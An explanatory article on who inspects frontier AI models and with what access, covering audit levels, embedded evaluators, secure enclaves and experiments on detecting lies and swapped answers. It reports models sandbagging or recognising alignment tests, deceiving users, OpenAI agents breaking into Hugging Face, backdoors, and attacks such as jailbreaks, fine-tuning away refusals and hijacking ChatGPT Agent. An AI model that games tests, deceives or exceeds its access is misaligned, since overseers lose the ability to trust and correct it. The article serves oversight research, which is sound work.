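# Who can inspect and interpret AI models: access, auditing and responsibility

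## What does it mean to inspect an AI model, and who does it?

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with a user's words to produce a reply. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples and feedback it receives. Inspecting a model means gathering evidence about what it can do, what it tends to do, and whether the protections around it work. The company that built the model does much of this itself. Since 2023, a small and varied group of outsiders has also inspected models, mostly frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

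Reading a language model's code does not show how the model will behave. An engineer can check whether an ordinary program deletes files by searching its source for the instruction that deletes them. The code that runs a language model contains no such line. It performs the same kinds of calculation whether the output is a recipe or a computer virus, and the difference lies in weights that nobody wrote by hand. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes models' abilities and behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has reported evidence that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after training that looked innocuous. Some researchers, in a field called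 interpretability, try to work out what goes on inside a model. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments at the end of 2025 still consisted of running the model and watching what it did.

A model may behave differently when the prompt changes, when it has a web browser, when filters screen its output, or when it gets more time to work. Evaluators use the word harness for the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that surround a model during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran on a practice network. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget tried. A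 score therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Getting a model to show the most it can do is a separate skill, called elicitation.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good test result may therefore not show how a model behaves in real use.

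### Observing, interpreting, deciding

Inspection involves three jobs, which people tend to blur together when they talk about "testing". Observing means running the model and recording what happens. Interpreting means working out what the record is evidence for. Deciding means choosing whether to release the model, hold it back, add a filter, or leave things alone.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how measuring a model's performance differs from reading its reasoning. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models work covertly against their developers, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model a scenario indicating that high scores might block its deployment or trigger unlearning (further training to remove a skill). GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of one task and 99.6% on another. Apollo also read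 the reasoning traces, the written record of the model's intermediate steps. In 52% of those samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, or it may sandbag only when it doesn't suspect that somebody is checking. The observations fit both explanations, and choosing between them is interpretation. OpenAI concluded that the test gave little behavioural evidence of sandbagging, along with a reason not to rely too heavily on that result. OpenAI also made the decision to release GPT-5.5.

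A developer can also do the observing itself and have outsiders help with the interpreting. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that, so OpenAI ran the experiments and asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the review, which took several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the reviewers recommended and recorded its reasons for turning down the rest.

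A press release could describe either arrangement as independent assessment, so a reader would need to know which one was used. In both, the developer kept the power to decide, but a public body could hold part of that power. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, after mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

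### Tests, attacks, audits and certificates

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. Evaluators typically give the model a set of tasks and report how many it completed. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include measurements of companies.

In red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for a way past a system's protections. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer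 systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. A working attack like this is strong evidence that a system is vulnerable. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a more skilled team might have got in.

An audit assesses a system or a company against a stated claim or standard and ends in a finding that others can rely on. For example, an evaluator might test how well a model writes malicious code, while an auditor might check whether the company followed its own policy on models that write it well. The auditor may use evaluations but will also want documents and interviews. When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft internal critique of it, written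 answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. They also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist in December 2025. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's announcement of an audit unless they know which claim the auditor checked and with what access.

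Certification goes one step further. A recognised body formally states that a product meets a standard, so buyers can rely on the certificate without reading the audit. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute promoting AI audits, draws a comparison with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries are tested for fire safety by independent laboratories, in an interview with Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Unlike a battery design, however, an AI system changes all the time, as developers update the model, the software around it and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Standards for assessing frontier AI are also new, so certifiers have little to certify against.

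Auditors in other industries also sort inspections by who carries them out. In a first-party inspection, the developer checks its own work. In a second-party inspection, a customer checks a supplier, as when a bank tests a model before giving it access to its accounts. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor a customer. This definition is broad enough to include direct competitors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025.

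### The kinds of inspector

| Kind of inspector | Examples | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team | Testing models from the inside; challenging colleagues' safety arguments |
| Nonprofits and similar research groups | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio | METR: what models can do unaided on long tasks. Apollo: covert disobedience. Transluce: whether developers' own tests are any good. SecureBio: biological weapons risk |
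| Commercial firms | Faculty (part of Accenture), Goodfire | Evaluations and adversarial testing; analysis of a model's internal workings |
| Government institutes | UK AISI, US CAISI | Risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; security flaws in products |
| Academics | University researchers and subject specialists | Expert knowledge of a field; new test methods; proposals for standards |
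| Uninvited researchers | Anyone who tests a public model without the developer's agreement | Questions the developer did not ask |

The rows overlap. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates some models with the developer's participation and others without it. Its public list of evaluations marks which are which, and its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen are labelled "no company involvement". Goodfire looks more like a specialist contractor than an inspector in the ordinary sense. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

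Subject specialists contribute judgement that a list of questions with fixed answers can't capture. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts tried biological scenarios of their own and used their judgement about real laboratory work to score how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Outside experts also take part through a standing network of red-teamers and public rewards for reporting security flaws (OpenAI, 2025).

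### From pilots to embedded evaluators

Outside testing began with a few informal pilots. The earliest on METR's list, in March 2023, covered GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center; it took its current name that December. In July 2023 Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators. Evaluators later began to specialise. For OpenAI's o1 model, Apollo tested for scheming while METR tested autonomy and skill at AI research, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Inspections then widened to cover companies as well as models. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, and in February and March 2026 it examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publishing the results in its *Frontier Risk Report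 (February to March 2026)*. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour. By September two leading developers had pledged to give evaluators permanent access.

The pledges came on 12 September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. In the first part of his three-part plan, every frontier company would embed a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access close to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The second and third parts called for coordination among companies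 in democracies, then among governments worldwide.

Amodei wanted evaluators inside AI companies to help rivals trust one another. He wrote that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime, and that this would go better if somebody could verify compliance. A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have slowed down too. Coordinating on pace raises competition-law problems, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver for it. A company can embed evaluators on its own, however, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea great the same day and added that "we will do the same", in a post that *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces.

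The idea has a model in banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this comparison itself in October, when it announced that six METR employees had office space and internal access at the company. But a bank examiner works for the regulator, while METR was there by Anthropic's invitation.

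OpenAI moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short (four months for Apollo's team of six, six weeks for Transluce), the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The lack of such a check seems the most serious omission, since it was the central task in Amodei's proposal. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first step, with more embedded work to follow, so it may still fulfil the pledge, though late.

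Supporters of outside inspection argue that it reduces hazards. Brundage and colleagues point to government testers who found safety problems that developers fixed before release, and they suggest that a company expecting inspection may take more care from the start. Critics worry that inspection disperses responsibility. Political theorists use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. If one organisation observes, another interprets and a third decides, each can say after an accident that it did its own part properly.

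Both claims could be true. CAISI found real flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and finding them protected users regardless of who would have been blamed. But the developer could still cite its outside testers in its defense if a flaw that none of them had looked for causes harm.

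## What can an inspector see at each level of access?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. With black-box access, an inspector can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words. White-box access lets the inspector examine the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. Each of these three levels includes the ones before it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, namely training data, code, internal test results, logs and staff. It is separate from the other three, since an inspector could read every document a company holds without running the model.

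Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help anyone with dangerous biology, such as making a virus spread more easily. This may mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refuses to answer, or that a separate program, called a classifier, blocks dangerous requests and replies. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the classifier and train it to stop refusing, but missing knowledge is harder to restore.

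### Black-box access

A black-box inspector would start by asking the model directly for dangerous biological information, then try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Jailbreaks can be written by hand or found by a program. An inspector can also develop an attack on an open model, whose internals anyone can examine, and then try it on the closed model being inspected. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

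One accurate and useful answer refutes the developer's claim, but no number of refusals confirms it. If the model refuses the same prompt 3,000 times in a row, the inspector can be 95% confident only that it complies less than about once in 1,000 tries. That result covers one prompt, and nobody could test every prompt. Black-box testing is particularly poor at finding backdoors, which are hidden bad behaviours triggered by a certain phrase. A model with a backdoor could refuse every biology question an inspector thinks of and still answer one that contains the trigger phrase.

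An inspector who gets a refusal also can't tell whether the model declined or a classifier blocked the request. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can fix this without exposing the model's internals. They count several extras as black-box access: switching the classifiers off, reading the model's reasoning, and testing a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the helpful-only version does badly on the biology questions, the result supports the claim in its strongest sense, although a more skilled tester might still get more out of it. If it answers well, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards.

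Black-box testing has the advantage that anyone can do it on the product people actually use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests.

### Grey-box access

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. A black-box inspector sees only the token drawn, while a grey-box inspector may also see the probabilities. Suppose the model opens its reply to a biology question with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with the start of an answer 0.1% of the time. Discovering this by sampling could take thousands of tries, but an inspector who can see the probabilities needs only one query. A reply that starts as an answer may still turn into a refusal or get the biology wrong, so this finding doesn't refute the claim, but the inspector can use it to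 decide which prompts to pursue.

Probabilities also help to measure a model's knowledge. If a model answers a multiple-choice virology question wrongly but gives the right answer a 45% chance, its score understates its knowledge. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that seeing the probabilities reduces the random variation in test results, so evaluators need fewer repeat runs. But the inspector sees probabilities only for the prompts they tried, so the backdoor would stay hidden.

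Writers disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues include retraining the model on the inspector's own examples, which Casper and colleagues classify as white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but no view inside the model. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses it for knowledge about the organisation that uses the model, even though the model itself may remain a black box. Anyone reading about a "grey-box audit" should therefore check what information the auditor received.

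### White-box access

With white-box access, an inspector can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. A program can use gradients, rather than guesswork, to revise a prompt step by step so that the model becomes less likely to refuse. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. In a latent-space attack, the inspector alters the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, instead of the prompt. If the model still refuses when its activations are pushed towards compliance, that is better evidence of safety than if it refuses a list of clever questions.

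An inspector who can retrain, or fine-tune, the model can test whether it knows the biology at all. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An inspector could remove the model's refusals in this way and then repeat the biology test. If the retrained model fails, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it passes, it already had the knowledge before retraining, provided that the inspector kept the tested biology out of the retraining examples.

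An inspector who can read a model's activations can also use interpretability methods. One method is to train a probe, a small program that detects a particular distinction in the activations. If no probe can predict from the activations whether a laboratory method would work, the model probably lacks that information. A successful probe is less informative, because a model may represent a distinction that it never uses.

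Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to large models. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, finds that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. It also warns that comprehensive audits are expensive for models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. White-box access to one model can't show an inspector whether the company runs another version with fewer safeguards.

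### Outside-the-box access

Documents and interviews can show what the developer did and what it already knows. For the biology claim, an inspector would want to know how much dual-use material (science with both peaceful and harmful uses) went into the training data and how much the filters missed. If the records show that the developer filtered only English-language papers, the inspector knows to test in other languages. Internal test reports may be even more useful, because the company's own testers may already have got a dangerous protocol out of the model. That would refute the claim before the inspector ran any tests.

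If the filtering records, the internal tests and the staff's accounts all agree, they support the claim. But records contain only what somebody wrote down, and a developer that chooses which ones to hand over can leave out unfavourable ones. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, outside-the-box access doesn't let an inspector test the model, so the inspector needs access to the model as well.

METR's team at Anthropic has broad access of this kind. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The lack of customer data could matter a lot for checking the biology claim, since real conversations are the most direct evidence of whether the safeguards work outside a test. Not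 seeing the architecture probably matters little for that claim.

### The Access Levels

Evaluators need information and time as well as access to a model. Charnock and colleagues combine all three into Access Levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
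|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, reasoning traces and classifiers that can be switched off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over sampling and the classifiers' responses | Adds detailed internal test methods and the settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
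| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fuller control over fine-tuning and full access to classifiers | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the result. They argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies now. Much of it has precedent. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and word probabilities before, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers and details of known weaknesses.

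AL3 had no such record. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement to let Goodfire analyse its models during training may begin such a record. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information about company practice and their own reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

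One kind of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with little time can get more reliable results from fewer runs if they can see word probabilities. But even a full copy of the training data would not make a backdoor easy to find from the outside.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator with AL3 access could learn almost everything about one model without learning anything about the company's other models. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues address this by covering the whole company. They grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and the top level allows for the possibility that the company is lying.

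| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What can still escape | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with word scores and reasoning; some documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots done |
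| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in places the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
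| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor could say something different about the biology claim at each level. An AAL-1 auditor could report finding no dangerous help in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had repeated a sample of the company's biology tests and checked that the deployed model was the one they examined. An AAL-3 auditor would use compute accounting, which tracks what a company's processors have been doing, to look for large training runs the company hadn't disclosed. AAL-4 is for conclusions that have to hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty.

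The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include, for example, any company that in the past year has built a system within three months of the state of the art. The paper describes its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 as uncertain, and they assume significant investment starting soon. METR's access to staff and internal systems at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, under which no part of the company is off limits.

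### What goes wrong in practice

Evaluators often get less access than any of these levels would suggest. Those who test a model only after its release, through the ordinary commercial service, face rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. The biology inspector who needed 3,000 answers to one prompt might be unable to collect enough for a statistically sound result. Brundage and colleagues therefore count generous rate limits as part of the minimum.

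Evaluators are often short of time as well. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually not to design a new test or repeat one that broke. Evaluators may then report that a model lacks an ability when they ran out of time to elicit it. Over 20 business days, though, a developer may keep changing the model and release something rather different from what the evaluators saw.

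A developer could also switch models on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues describe the temptation to submit a cautious version for safety tests, where it does better, and release a more obliging one, which sells better. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine's controls behaved. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. A partial remedy would be to give every version an arbitrary identification number. Users could then check that they have the version the evaluators tested without learning anything about its design, but they would have to trust the company to assign the numbers honestly. Brundage and colleagues instead want AAL-2 auditors to compare statistical patterns in the output of the tested and released models.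 They also propose that certificates should lapse automatically when a model changes materially, though nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should count.

### The developers' case for keeping doors closed

The most serious reason for developers to limit access is the risk of a leak. Model weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and anyone who steals them can use the model without its safeguards. Even access to word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator's record of how to get around the biology classifier could help a terrorist. A malicious evaluator could also misuse the helpful-only version.

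Trade secrets are harder to withhold from inspectors, because the same facts can matter to both inspectors and competitors. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a description of a training method can be very valuable. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry ideas between them unintentionally. Infobae reports that Anthropic says it withholds some safety information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

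Users also have an interest in secrecy, because training sets may include personal data from a company's other services. European data protection law may restrict sharing that data even with an auditor. Inspections also take staff time, since someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often in the busy weeks before a release.

Some of the motives for restricting access are less respectable. Casper and colleagues note that deeper access might expose weak performance or careless risk management, and bring legal liability. They also doubt that auditors are unusually likely to leak information. AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, so a departing employee may well be a greater risk than an auditor under a strict contract.

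### Secure access, and how ready it is

The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which an auditor can send code to those servers, run almost any white-box test and get the results back, but cannot copy the weights. In 2024 they considered the design of such a service an open research problem. An auditor who collects enough internal signals could reconstruct parts of the model, so someone has to decide which requests would reveal too much.

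Auditors can also inspect a model on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies negotiating a merger let a small "clean team" read secrets that it may not pass on to colleagues. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of every file opened add protection. On-site inspection needs no new technology, and METR's use of Anthropic's offices and computers shows that a frontier company can arrange it. To reduce the burden on staff, Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms that don't have to be renegotiated for each inspection.

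All of this protects the developer, but evaluators also have secrets, above all their test questions. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because of that exposure. A good set of biology questions may also be dangerous in itself. When evaluators run tests on the developer's own servers, they usually have to take the company's word that nobody is recording the questions.

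Bucknall and colleagues define this as a mutual privacy problem. It exists when the evaluator needs to know some of what the model's owner wants to hide, and the owner needs to know some of what the evaluator wants to hide. In the biology case, the evaluator may need the training data, while the developer may want to watch the tests to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits.

Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than let the developer see the test. They accept that evaluators who hide their methods may lose some of the developer's help. One objection to any such secrecy is that developers know best how to test their own models. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped more had it known the plan.

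A neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets and pass on only what each needs. This requires no technical advance, but both sides have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing it, but that work is still at an early stage and often protects only one side. In one protocol in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the auditor has to send its whole sample to the model's owner, which an evaluator with secret questions wants to avoid.

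The remaining option, hardware, has moved fastest. A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator check this fingerprint against the software they agreed on before the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved. In 2024 a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model, and five rows of biology data.

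By November 2026 the method had been tested on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The prompts, on subjects including biological and chemical weapons, came from AILuminate, a collection of safety tests by the organisation MLCommons. MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve, and no model has ever processed those. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, encrypted the prompts, and its staff then decrypted and judged the replies. The encryption slows the computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing.

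The guarantee was weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. Some of Google's code stayed secret, so AVERI couldn't check all of it but agreed to proceed. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI still had to place a good deal of trust in the company it was testing.

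Larger models need many processors working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the links between processors. This removes one obstacle, but Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. The pilot also didn't let the evaluator see inside the model, though it kept the evaluator's questions secret. AVERI therefore still had only black-box access to test the developer's claim about dangerous biology. It could refute the claim with one bad answer but couldn't confirm it with any number of good ones.

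## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

A developer gives up some secrecy whenever it grants deeper access, so it matters how much the audit improves. Researchers can measure this by staging audits where they already know the answer. For example, they might train a flaw into a model and count how often auditors with different kinds of access find it.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people debating access have neglected the auditor's need for data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, and for computing power. If a developer refuses to show a model's internals, an auditor might accept more queries instead. The paper's experiments test when this would work.

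### How the experiments work

In these experiments, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers train it to do one audit task, using cases where they know the truth, and then score it on new cases. The probe receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see, such as the model's answers alone or its activations as well, and produces a judgement, such as how likely a reply is to be a lie. A probe with more parameters (adjustable numbers) represents an auditor with more computing power.

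At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the model's output. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels add the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained a probe for every combination of the access levels, query counts and probe sizes they tested. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices to see how much the scores varied by chance.

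When the probe estimates a number, the reported measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its estimates and the true values. If the true figure is 0.20 and the probe's two estimates are 0.15 and 0.25, the mean absolute error is 0.05.

AUROC measures how well the probe separates honest answers from dishonest ones. The probe gives each answer a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

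### Fairness gaps: more queries help most

If a bank's software approves 60% of the men who apply for a loan and 50% of the women, its fairness gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, with gaps of many sizes. The probe had to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups.

More access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was large enough to use them.

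This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can see the outputs has the right kind of information and only needs more examples. With four queries, the auditor sees two decisions per group, so each group's observed approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Looking inside the classifier helps a little, but querying it about more applicants helps much more.

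### Swapped answers: outputs alone are useless

A dishonest developer could defeat a fairness audit by reporting false answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated one such method with another 1,500 small classifiers. When the auditor asks about one applicant, the developer returns the model's response to another. The developer picks a substitute who gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence and who otherwise resembles the original applicant as closely as possible.

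With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same for every applicant, so the auditor could spot the swap only by already knowing the model's real answer. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details of the applicant that later layers have discarded, so the probe can detect that the activations don't fit the person the auditor asked about.

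These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69. The average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than guessing at any level of access. Adding queries helped up to about 100, but very little after that.

The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version, the developer chose the most similar applicant with the opposite result. Such applicants tend to be borderline cases, so the model's confidence was suspiciously low, and the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might also forge the activations, which the experiment didn't simulate. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, because the forged layers would have to be consistent with one another over many queries.

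### Lies: one layer adds a lot, for familiar lies

The lie detection tests used real language models, four open ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each conversation, the model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then a question about whether a simple statement was true. In one case the statement was that Bishkek is a city, and Meta's Llama, told to deceive, replied that it is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply but never the instruction.

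| What the probe receives | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The above, plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above, plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These are averages over the four models, with the largest probe. On average, a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The five deeper layers added very little. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

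The probe can extract little from the reply alone because it receives only a compressed count of the words. It has no information about geography, so a false sentence about Bishkek looks much like a true one. The hidden layer comes from a model that has learned that Bishkek is a city and has just been instructed to deceive, so it may carry traces of both the fact and the instruction. Goyal and colleagues suspect that their probe partly detects the instruction.

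A person with an atlas would have caught the Bishkek lie from the text alone. The scores are therefore a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same access, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The measured advantage of seeing a hidden layer is probably too large for facts that anyone can look up. Seeing that layer should help more with lies that outsiders can't check, such as a model's denial that it knows something.

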